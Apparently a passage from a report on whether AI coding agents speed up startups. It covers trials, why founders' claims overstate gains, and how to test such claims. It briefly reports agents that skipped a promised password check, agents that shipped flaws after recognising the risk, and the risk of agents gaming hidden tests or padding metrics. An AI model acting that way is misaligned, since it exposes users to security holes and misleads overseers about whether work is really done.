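| Chance of gaining paying customers | 1.18x (11 percentage points higher) |
| Revenue | 1.9x |
| Outside investment wanted | 0.6x (about $220,000 less) |
| Demand for staff | No change |

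The revenue result is striking, but 1.9x as much revenue is not a 1.9x speed-up. It puts a startup just under seven weeks ahead if its revenue grows 10% a week, or three and a half months ahead if its revenue grows 20% a month.

Because the control group had the same AI tools, the trial measures the value of knowing where to use them, not the gain from AI itself. The result is therefore more useful to a founder who already pays for a coding agent, but it can't be used to check a claim that an agent replaced months of work.

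A one-hour weekly workshop is a small change to have such a large effect, and a repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller one. Revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of startups, so a few big successes probably raised the average a lot. One startup went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four paying customers during the ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. Founders also reported some of the data themselves, according to Buteau.

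The researchers' preregistered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), listed survival six months after the programme as a primary outcome and revenue as a secondary one. The paper appeared in March 2026, too early to report six-month survival. A startup that grew quickly for ten weeks may not have kept its customers.

An earlier experiment found no gain on average. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya to get business advice from either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), the assistant raised revenue by 15% for those whose businesses had been doing well and lowered it by 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly. The experiment tested advice rather than coding, and GPT-4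 is now an old model. But the strongest businesses gained the most in both experiments, so the results that the most successful founders report may not be a good guide to what the average founder can expect.

### What AI doesn't shorten

The extra tasks in the 515-startup trial were work a team can do on its own, such as building the product, designing web pages and modelling finances. According to Buteau, the startups that studied AI reorganisation did no more customer interviews or investor pitches than the control group. Those tasks depend on other people's time, as do customers' security reviews and regulators' approvals, which take just as long however quickly the founder wrote the code.

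Earning users' trust also takes time. Isabella Young spent months using Claude to build Novie, a parenting app that gives advice on sleep, nutrition and child development. CoAligned, an Australian studio, then rebuilt it before it reached the App Store in November 2026. Young told Dynamic Business that "one bad experience reflects on the brand", and wanted a team that would test everything thoroughly. The article doesn't give the length or cost of the rebuild, and CoAligned benefits if people believe AI-built apps need experts. But Young's account fits a pattern that Cao and Bhatia describe, in which founders start on a quick AI platform and leave it when they need better security or have more users than the first version can handle.

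Young's months with Claude may still have been worthwhile, since they produced something to show people and to hand over. A founder who starts by paying a studio risks paying for a product that nobody wants.

### Does cheap building help founders learn, or make them launch too early?

Founders usually can't tell which idea will work, so faster testing helps by letting them try more ideas. Suppose a founder has enough savings for two years. Each idea takes four months to build and two more to find out whether people will pay, which leaves time for four ideas. If an agent cuts the building time to one month, each idea takes three months and the founder can try eight. With a 10% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one idea works rises from 34% to 57%.

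That is a large benefit from a 2x speed-up of the whole cycle, but it depends on the ideas and products being as good as before. If the founder thinks less about each idea, or launches it half-finished, and the chance of success falls to 5% per attempt, eight attempts again give a 34% chance of at least one success. The founder has worked just as long and disappointed twice as many groups of early users.

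Lu and colleagues list premature launch and an "illusion of readiness" among the downsides of generative AI. A polished screen can make a product look finished when nobody has tested what is behind it. They also warn that AI can make founders overconfident. Many of the studies they review cover other kinds of work, so these are reasonable worries more than measured effects on startups.

The launch data fit both views. Among solo founders on Product Hunt, the share of products with no update on the site within a year rose from 95.1% to 97% after ChatGPT. Kim, Kang and Song read this as more short-lived experiments. The figure doesn't show whether founders saved months by dropping bad ideas after a week or wasted good ideas by dropping them because the first version was poor. It also counts founders who kept improving a product without posting about it. The share was so high before ChatGPT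 that most launches on the site were evidently experiments already.

Research from 2018, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that an earlier fall in the cost of starting a company led to more investments but weaker long-term performance. Amazon had begun renting out computing power, so startups no longer had to buy their own servers, and investors backed more of them with less scrutiny. Gupta and colleagues think generative AI may turn out better because it keeps saving labour as a company grows, whereas renting servers mainly cut the cost of starting. Their data support this for companies that already existed, which raised later rounds more often.

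The risk of launching early also depends on the product. A game that crashes loses some players, but its maker can release another next month. A parenting app that gives bad advice about a baby's sleep can do harm, and a company whose early product fails may not get a second meeting with a hospital or bank. Founders can limit the risk by showing an early version to a few people who know it is a test, and still learn most of what a public launch would teach them.

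## Why do personal accounts tend to overstate the gain?

Software startups raised their first funding about 1.25x sooner after Copilot came out, and products in AI-heavy categories launched about 1.2x sooner, but founders and engineers report gains of 30x, 100x or more. Part of the difference is real, because the studies cover weaker tools and average users. The rest comes from how people arrive at their figures, and most of the causes below affect people who are telling the truth.

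### The baseline is a memory

Jaana Dogan compared an hour of work with Claude Code to a year of work at Google. That year included everything the engineers had to do besides programming, and Dogan's first post mentioned that "not everyone is aligned" on the options. In a later post, quoted by PPC Land, Dogan blamed complexity and red tape for slowing work across the industry.

Someone building a toy version over a holiday has no colleagues to persuade. Dogan would have avoided the same meetings by writing the toy by hand, so most of the time saved on meetings comes from working alone. The agent causes that saving only when it makes working alone possible, as it does for a founder who would otherwise have had to hire a team.

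People made this mistake long before AI. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks drew on his time managing IBM's operating system OS/360 and complained that estimates of software work confuse effort with progress. A project can take twelve months even if less than twelve months of work went into what it finally delivers.

If there was no earlier project to compare with, people have to guess how much work it would have been by hand, and they can guess too low or too high. Brooks thought all programmers were optimists who assume each task will take only as long as it "ought" to. Such a programmer would underestimate the work and so understate what AI saved. Founders who can't program are more likely to think of what a company would charge or how long a team would take. Jon Cheney's estimate for GenAIPI's platform, for example, was 20 to 30 times a contractor's quote.

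The developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and they were judging work they had just done. A founder thinking back to a previous company can easily misjudge by more.

### The second build is easier

A team that spends a year building a system also learns which designs fail. Dogan wrote that it takes years to ground ideas in products, but that it is now "totally trivial" to use that knowledge to build the product again. Gene Sobolev made the same point about rebuilding a three-year project in hours.

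When an agent rebuilds an existing system, the fair comparison is with an engineer rebuilding it by hand, which is also much quicker than building it the first time. Suppose the original took 1,000 hours, 600 of them spent on dead ends, and the same engineer could now rewrite it in 300. An agent that needs 10 hours of the engineer's time is 30x faster than the rewrite by hand, but someone describing the project will probably compare it with the original 1,000 hours and claim 100x.

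Dogan's case fits this less well than Sobolev's, because Claude Code seems to have reached the winning design without being told it. But Dogan needed the year of failed attempts to recognise it as the winner. Somebody new to the problem would have had a plausible design without knowing whether it was better than the alternatives. Dogan advised sceptics to try agents in a field they already know well, so that they can judge the result.

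### A prototype is not a product

Brooks began his book with newspaper stories about two programmers in a remodelled garage who outdo the best efforts of large teams. Programmers believe these stories, he wrote, because they know they could write code much faster than the 1,000 statements a year reported for industrial teams. He argued that garage duos hadn't replaced all the teams because they produce something different.

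The duo makes a program, which is complete in itself and which its author can run on the computer where it was written. A "programming product" is one that anybody can run, test, repair and extend, with many kinds of data. It needs more general code, a large bank of tests and thorough documentation, which Brooks estimated would make it cost at least three times as much as the program.

A program that also has to work as part of a larger system must exchange information with the other parts in precisely agreed ways, stay within limits on memory and computer time, and pass tests in combination with those parts. Brooks estimated that this multiplies the effort by another three or more. A "programming systems product", which is both a product and part of a system, therefore takes about nine times as much effort as the original program.

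Brooks's factor of nine is one manager's rule of thumb from half a century ago. Startups can now rent much of what his teams had to build, and agents write tests and documentation too, so the ratio for a simple web product may be well below nine. It could be higher for software that handles payments or medical records.

Still, many of the most impressive demonstrations are programs in Brooks's sense. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor ran thousands of agents for a week, and they made the vast majority of the commits to a web browser. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected the code to have imperfections. Dogan was just as open about the toy version, but "a year in an hour" is easier to repeat than the explanation that followed it.

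### Striking successes get published

An engineer at DoorDash wrote about finding a way to make long-running agents useful, after experiments with teams of agents that "mostly produced expensive AI slop". Most success stories leave out the failed attempts. If a job would take 100 hours by hand and the successful attempt took 5, the speed-up is 20x, but it falls to 2x if 45 hours of failed attempts came first. The 2x figure understates the gain if the engineer uses the method again, because the lessons from those attempts also save time on later jobs.

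People also choose which of their results to talk about. In METR's analysis of its staff's transcripts, staff member A's best session had a speed-up of 196x, while A's average was 11.6x. If A had posted only about the best session, the reported speed-up would have been accurate by METR's method but about 17 times A's average.

People also share bad experiences. Willison (2026), in *A quote from voxium*, reproduced an anonymous engineer's post about a large company where Claude Code writes everything from specifications to reports and "Nobody is reading anything". Readers may therefore see many triumphs and disasters but few reports of a modest gain such as 1.3x. Nobody knows how many failures go unreported, so there is no standard way to correct for them.

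### Some tellers gain from the story

Lichtenberg reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (June 2026) that Boris Cherny had written no code by hand for eight months. I see no reason to doubt it.

 But that is a claim about who types the code, and Anthropic benefits when customers hear it as a claim about speed.

Investors tell such stories as well. In *A Claude Catharsis*, Agarwal concludes after a weekend of coding with Claude that a life's work has become free and abundant. Agarwal is a partner at the venture firm South Park Commons, and venture investors gain if people believe tiny teams can build anything. But Agarwal also has more than 20 years of programming experience, including as Dropbox's chief technology officer, and so is well placed to judge code.

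Founders raising money have the most direct interest in reporting a large gain. Bozovic (2026), in *They felt 3x faster with AI. The clock said 19% longer*, warns investors that METR's survey median of 3x sounds like a measurement when it appears in a pitch deck. Bozovic is chief technology officer of Angels Den, which introduces startups to investors, and considers such lines honest mistakes.

Self-interest often biases what people believe before they say anything. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, has predicted that there will be more software and more builders than ever. Willison (2026) hopes the prediction is right but advises caution, because GitLab's share price had halved in a year and a company in that position has "a strong incentive to believe" it.

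Commercial interest doesn't explain everything. Dogan, for example, was praising a competitor's product, and companies that sell code review or professional development benefit when AI-written code looks bad.

### The costs come later

Accounts usually end at the launch, or earlier. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure what happens afterwards.

Security is the most worrying part. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications that agents had written almost entirely. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and 8.4 days between its first and last commits. They audited 200 that were live on the internet, using AI auditors and checking the findings by hand. They found at least one security flaw in 91% of these applications and rated 66% of the flaws critical or high in severity. In one application,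 the agent left a note to add a password check later but never added it, so the login accepted users without checking their passwords.

The study has no comparison group of similar applications written by hand, so it can't show how much of this is due to AI. The study also reran 70 of the flawed tasks with a newer model. The agent repeated the flaw in 25.7% of runs, and in 11.0% when the request also asked for code that was "ready for production". A stronger model did no better than the standard one. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent had recognised the risk but gone ahead.

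Upkeep is harder to assess. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The researchers estimate that these problems then slowed the projects down. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker.

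Other evidence points the opposite way. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people in 100 popular projects. In the first month, people and agents changed the AI-written files about half as often as the human-written ones, and a smaller share of the changes to them were bug fixes. The code could have been good, but the researchers also suggest that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or that nobody was using some of it. People still made 83% of the changes to the AI-written files.

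Agents do somewhat worse when they build on code written by agents. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents did on the same task when they started from a person's code or an agent's code. Both versions had passed the existing tests. Success rates were usually lower on the agent's code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code handled errors and unexpected input.

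In a similar experiment, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found an average drop of 5.6 points, or 14.0 points if the software also had to pass the tests for all earlier changes. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code already passed those tests. Patel and colleagues found a gap even in code that passed, perhaps because they used older models or because their tests missed the differences in error handling. Either way, a founder who makes the agent pass every old test before finishing a change can probably avoid much of this problem.

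A team can also lose track of how its own product works. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people write one short piece of code by hand and another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. Participants wrote faster with the chatbot. But they later searched the code they had written by hand about 1.2x as fast as the chatbot-assisted code, and found 1.11x as many of the planted errors in it. The differences are modest, and the study used very short tasks and a weak model.

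In a larger system, the loss may stay hidden for a long time. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' experiences, concludes that it can go unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), some teams accept code that nobody can explain, then have the agent fix its bugs. This works as long as the agent can fix them.

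Muji (2026) gives a founder's account in *创业第一年* ("The first year of a startup"). Muji, a philosophy graduate with a marketing background, wrote about 400,000 lines of code with Cursor at the design startup Seede. Building became faster, but problems with maintenance, review and access permissions also arrived sooner. Muji moved the company's website from vibe-coded pages to a home-made content management system, and finally to an established third-party one.

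Later work on the code reduces the largest claimed speed-ups the most. Suppose a 100-hour job takes 5 hours with an agent, a speed-up of 20x, but the code later needs 20 more hours of repairs than hand-written code would. The speed-up falls to 4x. If the job had taken 50 hours with the agent, the same repairs would only reduce the speed-up from 2x to about 1.4x.

### Taking "a year in an hour" apart

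Dogan's claim is a useful example of how these corrections add up, because Dogan later explained so much of it. The table takes the year, the hour and the several versions from Dogan. Every other number is an assumption for illustration.

| Correction | Assumption | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A calendar year against an hour | 8,760 | 1 | 8,760x |
| Count hours worked on the system | Four engineers working 2,000 hours each, a quarter of it on designing, coding and testing | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000x |
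| Keep only the design that survived | Four versions took equal effort | 500 | 1 | 500x |
| Keep only the part reproduced | The toy version is a ninth of the full system, as in Brooks's rule | 56 | 1 | 56x |
| Add the human time | Three more hours to write the prompt, check the result and fix it | 56 | 4 | 14x |

The multiplier has fallen by a factor of more than 600 to 14x, which is still enough to cut a week and a half of work to half a day.

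The assumptions could easily be wrong in either direction. With ten engineers instead of four, the result is 35x. If Google's own versions were also rough, there is no reason to divide by nine, and the result is 125x. If the agent would have found the winning design without Dogan's knowledge, the hours spent on the other versions should also count, which gives 56x. But if Dogan could have rewritten the toy by hand in half the time because of what Dogan learned during the year, the result is 7x.

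All of these figures are for a toy version. Suppose Dogan wanted the full system, which took 500 hours. The toy covers 56 of those hours and takes 4 with agents. If agents do the other 444 hours of work 2x as fast, that work takes 222 hours and the whole project takes 226, a 2.2x speed-up. If they do it 5x as fast, the project takes about 93 hours, a 5.4x speed-up. A founder who sees a prototype built in an afternoon and expects the same speed-up for the whole product will greatly underestimate the time to launch.

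### When an account understates the gain

People who run several agents may underestimate what they gain. In a survey of 99 professional developers reported by PPC Land, 29 said they used several agents at once. Suppose a founder finishes five projects in parallel in a 40-hour week, and each would have taken 80 hours by hand. If the founder describes only one project, the speed-up appears to be 2x. Across all five, the founder did 400 hours of work in 40, which is 10x.

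Multipliers also leave out the value of work that people wouldn't have attempted without AI, such as Muji's 400,000 lines of code. That value can be small, as Cadillac tasks show.

The trials that make the accounts look inflated tested older tools. In *Grounded take on agentic coding*, the owner of the learning platform iximiuz Labs describes adding about 50,000 lines to a product that had reached 100,000 in three years, and says such output was unthinkable even in mid-2025. If this took a month, as the account suggests, the pace was about 18 times the previous monthly average. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, but the owner, who will have to maintain the code, says most of the features were non-trivial.

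### Which claims hold up best

Most of these corrections don't affect claims about small tools that people build for themselves. The builder wants a program in Brooks's sense, so the ninefold difference doesn't apply, and a fault harms nobody else. The baseline is still a guess, so a claimed 500x speed-up might really be 50x.

Claims about copying or porting an existing program are also fairly reliable, especially when somebody recorded how long the original took and the original's tests can check the copy. But a program is easier to build the second time, so these claims are weak evidence of how much agents speed up inventing a product.

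The next strongest accounts come from people who have maintained a live product for months and still report a large gain, since they have already done some of the later work. Claims that a product found paying customers can also be solid, but the customers are evidence only that the product exists and is worth something. The claimed speed-up usually rests on a guess about a team that the founder never hired. The weakest claims compare a year of work at a large organisation with an hour of one person's work, or rely on the AI's own estimate of how long a team would have needed.

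## How could a claim of months reduced to minutes be tested?

Jon Cheney's account of GenAIPI is a good claim to test because it comes with two baselines that disagree. Cheney built the platform in about 35 hours. At $100 an hour, the contractor's quote of $105,000 would buy 1,050 hours of work, for a speed-up of 30x. Cheney's own estimate of $2–3 million for a traditional team would buy 20,000 to 30,000 hours, for a speed-up of 570x to 860x. Both baselines are guesses about work nobody did. An experiment could measure the speed-up instead, and it wouldn't need many people to detect one this large.

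### The specification and the finish line

Someone who won't be one of the builders writes the specification first. For GenAIPI, it would require the site to sell a course, show the lessons, mark a test, issue a certificate and refund a payment. It should also rule out some features, because otherwise builders with agents will add extras that the others have no time for, and the two groups will make different products. A test that starts from a written specification leaves out the weeks a founder spends working out what to build. An organiser who wants to include that work can hand out interview transcripts instead, as the trial at the Indian IT firm did in one of its two sessions.

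The finish line probably matters most, since a prototype can take a small fraction of the work of a product. Here a site counts as finished once it has passed three checks:

- hidden acceptance tests, which check that each feature does what the specification says
- a security check by an outsider
- a week of use by, say, 50 people without a serious fault

The builders see only a few sample tests, because an agent that saw all of them could write code that passes the tests and does little else. Tests alone would still be too lenient, since maintainers reject a lot of agent-written code that passes them. A builder whose site fails a check is told which one, and the time spent fixing it counts toward the total.

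The organiser publishes all of this before anyone starts, along with the result that would count against the claim.

### The builders

The builders should be experienced web developers who have never made a course platform, because a second build is easier than the first. A third group of non-programmers like Cheney, all using agents, could show how often such people finish.

With only a few builders, assigning AI purely at random could easily put the faster people in one group, so the organiser first gives everyone the same half-day task. The two fastest form a pair, then the next two, and so on. A coin toss in each pair decides who works with AI.

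Some people will leave if they are assigned to work without AI. In a pilot for *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), one participant quit after learning they would have to do so. The researchers then told later participants only that the study was about how developers program with a certain kind of web application. Withholding the details may be acceptable for a two-hour task, but for a build that takes months, the organiser has to tell people what they are agreeing to and pay them enough to accept it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly at higher pay, for the same reason.

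If nobody will work without AI, the organiser can compare a newer model with an older one, as METR did in its pilot. A weak tool is a better stand-in for working by hand. Balepur and colleagues, for example, gave half of their students a chatbot limited to five-line snippets. As long as the weak tool helps at all, the measured speed-up is a lower limit on the speed-up over working by hand.

### The clock and the graders

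Each builder does no other work during the build and records active human time, counting each hour once no matter how many agents are running. Screen recordings allow spot checks of these times. Builders who know that someone may watch the recording probably concentrate harder than usual, but this should affect both groups. The organiser also records the calendar time and the cost of running the agents.

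The size of the gain can depend on whether it is measured in money or in time. Cheney's 35 hours at $100 an hour plus about $140 for Replit come to about $3,640, so the build was 29x cheaper than the contractor's quote. If Replit had cost $3,500, the build would have been 15x cheaper, with the same saving in human time.

Experienced developers then grade the finished sites and their code without knowing who used AI. The grading could follow *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary work by coding agents, which recruited people with at least five years of professional experience, hid which model had done each piece of work and put the pieces in random order. The organiser also has to remove any trace of the tool. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming itself to the description of a pull request and names the model in its commits. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work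 Done* (Hua, 2026) used these lines to identify the model behind each change. The organiser can also ask graders to guess which sites came from agents. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding didn't work.

An LLM judge would be cheaper than human graders, but it can misjudge newer models, which matter most. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that the centre tuned on four older AI systems until it accepted the same 3.3% of their work as people did. On two newer models, the judge accepted far more work than people did.

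The sites stay online for 90 days, and each gets the same simulated customers and the same few requests for changes. Programmers who didn't build the site make the changes, because the original builder of a startup's first version may well have left by then. The organiser adds the hours spent on changes, fixes and rework to each group's total and recalculates the speed-up. Hua counted merged changes that a later pull request undid within 30 days, but counting only reversals would miss many faults, because developers often repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it.

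### How many builders?

Build times vary a lot, and a few people take much longer than the rest. Taking logarithms spreads the times more evenly and turns a ratio into a difference. If the typical build takes *T*₀ hours without AI and *T*₁ hours with it, the speed-up is R = *T*₀/*T*₁, and the average log times differ by ln R.

Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of the log times within each group. The number of builders needed in each group is then roughly

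*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / (ln R)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when AI makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of size R. The 2 accounts for the random error in each of the two groups. Since 2(1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7, the formula simplifies to 15.7σ²/(ln R)².

If σ is 1, about two thirds of builders take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one. A σ of 1 is probably a reasonable guess. ErnestScribbler found that an error the size of the spread between people would change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Since ln 2.3 ≈ 0.83, σ would be about 0.8 for people working by hand. Builders with agents may vary more, because an agent that gets stuck can delay someone by days.

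| Speed-up to detect | Builders per group if σ = 1 | Builders per group if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 470 | 300 |
| 1.5x | 95 | 61 |
| 2x | 33 | 21 |
| 10x | 3 | 2 |

The formula is too optimistic for very small groups, and an exact calculation gives five builders per group for a 10x speed-up. Five also makes sense without a formula, because if AI made no difference, the chance that all five builders with AI would finish before all five without it would be 1 in 252.

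Measuring the size of a speed-up takes more builders than detecting one. With five builders per group and σ = 1, the 95% confidence interval extends a factor of 4.3 either way, so a measured speed-up of 100x would have an interval from 23x to 430x. Narrowing the interval to a factor of two either way would take about 17 builders per group. For GenAIPI, five per group would probably be enough. If the test found 30x, the interval would run from 7x to 130x, which would rule out Cheney's estimate of 570x or more.

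Testing a large claim therefore takes few builders, but each one working by hand may need months. At 1,050 hours each, five of them would cost $525,000. Stopping everybody after 350 hours would limit that group's cost to $175,000. If none of the five has finished by then and the builders with AI needed 35 hours, the speed-up is more than 10x. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a report on a small trial inside a company, lists its time limits as a weakness because nobody could tell how long the unfinished tasks would have taken, but a lower limit on the speed-up is often enough to test a claim of 100x.

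Testing with a smaller product would cost even less. If the product takes 100 hours to build by hand, the group without AI costs about $50,000, while a trial able to detect a 1.2x speed-up on a ten-hour task would take 940 people and about 8,600 hours, or $860,000. But a small product may make the agent look better than it would on a larger system, because it leaves out much of the work of fitting the parts together.

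The test needs fewer people if the organiser knows something about the builders in advance. If their times on the half-day task have a correlation of 0.6 with their times on the real build, adjusting for the half-day times cuts the number needed by 36%, from 470 to about 300. The forecasts that Becker and colleagues collected from their developers predicted actual times about that well.

Testing each person both with and without AI can help even more, because it no longer matters that some people are faster than others. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested 20 students this way as they read Java code, which was enough to expect to detect a change of about 6% in their reaction times. Build times vary far more than reaction times, but the same advantage applies. Since people would learn from building GenAIPI once, each person could instead build two different products of similar size,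 with one chosen at random to be built with AI. If the log of each person's speed-up had a spread of 0.7, about ten people would be enough to detect a 2x speed-up, compared with 66 in two separate groups.

### What each design can show

The GenAIPI test is one of several designs, and each measures something slightly different.

| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds the same product, and chance decides who uses AI | The speed-up on that product, at a quality that graders can compare | Whether the product resembles anyone's usual work |
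| People list their own tasks, and chance decides which ones allow AI | The speed-up on real work, with each person as their own comparison | Tasks that people hold back, and work they take on only because of AI |
| Chance decides which people have AI for all their work | Changes in what people choose to do and how they learn over months | People who refuse, and small effects unless hundreds take part |
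| Every team gets AI, on a date that chance decides | The effect on whole teams, including their reviews | Long-term effects, since the comparison group disappears |
| An outside event takes a tool away | The effect on people who had chosen the tool | The gain from AI as a whole, if people switch to another tool |

Fixed tasks are the best way to test a founder's claim, because the claim is usually about one product. They can also be reused. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a set of perhaps 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI. The organisers would estimate once how long each takes by hand (80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, say), then pay engineers to do the whole set with every new model, which the post estimates would cost about $10,000 each time. The weakness is that the time by hand is again a guess. Paying people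 to do five of the 80-hour tasks by hand would cost about $40,000, and the results could be used to check the estimates for every later model.

Staggered rollout works best when a lottery sets the dates. The electronics manufacturer in the Copilot trials did this, while the companies that Chen and Stratton studied adopted agents whenever they were ready. Employees find a staggered rollout easier to accept because everyone eventually gets the tool. A small startup has only one team, so it can't use this design.

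An outside event can sometimes substitute for random assignment. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5's release, a US export control directive made it unavailable for 19 days. Hua compared 297 developers who had used it in those three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Fable 5's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, and most of those developers switched to Opus 4.8. Their share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

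The design is strong because the developers didn't choose when to lose the model, but the outcome measure is weak. Before Fable 5 existed, about 93% of their pull requests were already merged within a week, so a better model had almost no room to raise the figure. The result is decent evidence that the merge rate doesn't distinguish one strong model from the next, but poor evidence of how much time either model saves.

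Even a carefully run trial can also mislead on its own. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis of METR's first trial, estimates that a repeat could find anything from 0.34x to 2.2x without any change in the AI, if the true effect varied between trials as much as it does in medicine and economics. An organiser who can afford 30 builders would therefore learn more by having ten build each of three different products than by having all 30 build the same one.

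### A version for a startup's own backlog

A startup can test the speed-up by randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each job on its own list, as Becker and colleagues did with open-source projects. This is more practical than having ten engineers each build the whole product, which a startup can't pay for.

Before starting, the founders write down each job, what will count as finished, and how many hours they would expect it to take by hand. They should include only jobs that customers have asked for or that the product needs. Otherwise, the list will fill up with jobs that an agent might do quickly but that matter little. The founders then toss a coin for each job to decide whether they may use an agent. Becker and colleagues first used a more complex method that balanced the two groups of jobs, but dropped it because the developers' lists were too short.

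If σ is 1 and the forecasts are as good as those in METR's trial, the founders need about 42 jobs to detect a 2x speed-up, with 21 done by hand. They can do fewer by hand if they assign only a quarter of the jobs that way, which raises the total to about 56 but lowers the number done by hand to 14. If those 14 jobs take four hours each by hand and AI really is 2x faster, the test adds 28 hours to the founders' work.

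Once a job is on the list, it has to stay in the test. A founder with a 20-hour job will be tempted to hold it back, as developers did in METR's second trial. If the founders give up on a job after ten hours of doing it by hand, they record it as taking at least ten hours and don't quietly pass it to an agent.

When a job is finished, the founders divide the hours it took, including review, by the forecast. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios in each group. If the mean is 1.2 for jobs done by hand and 0.5 for jobs done with AI, the speed-up is 1.2/0.5, or 2.4x. After 90 days, they add the hours spent on fixes and recalculate the speed-up.

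This is much rougher than the GenAIPI test, and the founders know which jobs they did with AI. But one founder can at least review the other's changes without being told which ones used AI. The trial in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* shows how easily a small test can go wrong. Four developers took part on the first day and three on the second, and the company redesigned its agent in between. The team lead was the only assessor and knew which solutions came from the agent. A startup that changes models halfway through its test should at least note which jobs came before the change.

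The backlog test measures uplift on old tasks, or something close to it. It can't show whether the founders would have done better that month by dropping half the backlog and talking to customers.

### Which company metrics help

Most companies will never run an experiment, so they judge AI from figures they already collect. Researchers haven't agreed on which figures to use. The review by Wittig and Mailach found 187 markers of productivity in only 45 studies. Studies even recorded the time a task takes in different ways, including measured hours, a percentage, a rating on a scale and remarks in interviews.

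The choice of measure affects the answer. In the review, 71% of the results based on people's perceptions favoured AI, compared with 55% of the objective ones. Some survey questions can't distinguish no change from a decline, because someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity could mean either. Studies also rarely consider other explanations for their results. The review found 44 factors that could have influenced the results, such as a developer's experience, but 21 came from METR's first trial alone.

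The typical study uses five markers. If each has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, so a test should name one main outcome in advance.

Lines of code are a poor main outcome because agents write wordier code. Pull requests are a little better because somebody usually decides that each one is worth adding, but that person may be the author. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from Hua's study, 95% of the merged ones were merged by their own authors, and 90% of the whole sample had no approval from anyone else.

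Two frameworks try to do better than a single count. SPACE covers satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. DORA, which comes from a research programme on how companies deliver software, began with four measures:

- how often a team puts changes live
- how long a change takes to get there
- what share of changes cause a failure
- how quickly the team recovers

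DORA is the more useful of the two for checking a claim about speed. It tracks changes until they reach users and measures failures as well as speed, so you can see when a team ships faster by breaking things. But it doesn't adjust for the size of a change, and a startup with 30 users may record few failures only because nobody has used the broken feature yet.

SPACE is more useful as a reminder of what a speed figure leaves out. A satisfied team isn't necessarily a faster one. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, which is a speed-up of less than 1.03x in a 40-hour week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34. Developers using agents would probably report larger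 savings than these users of a coding assistant, but there is no reason to expect their satisfaction to be a better guide to speed.

Chen and colleagues argue that both frameworks predate AI assistants and miss some of the assistants' effects. They used 11 interviews to identify six things to watch: self-sufficiency, frustration and mental effort, the rate of finishing tasks, how easy the code is to review, technical expertise, and a sense of owning the work. Most existing measures leave out the last two, which take the longest to appear. A founder could check both by asking the team, every few months, to explain and repair a part of the product without an agent.

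Any of these figures becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A team that has to merge more pull requests can split each change into three and report a 3x gain. The company that ordered its engineers to double their pull requests seems to have avoided this, but agents make padding much easier because they can split a change or add 1,000 lines of needless tests in a minute. Figures that depend on outsiders, such as the number of paying customers or of requests that a customer agrees are solved, are harder to inflate. They also change slowly and depend on much besides coding, so a startup with few customers will learn more about its speed from the coin toss.
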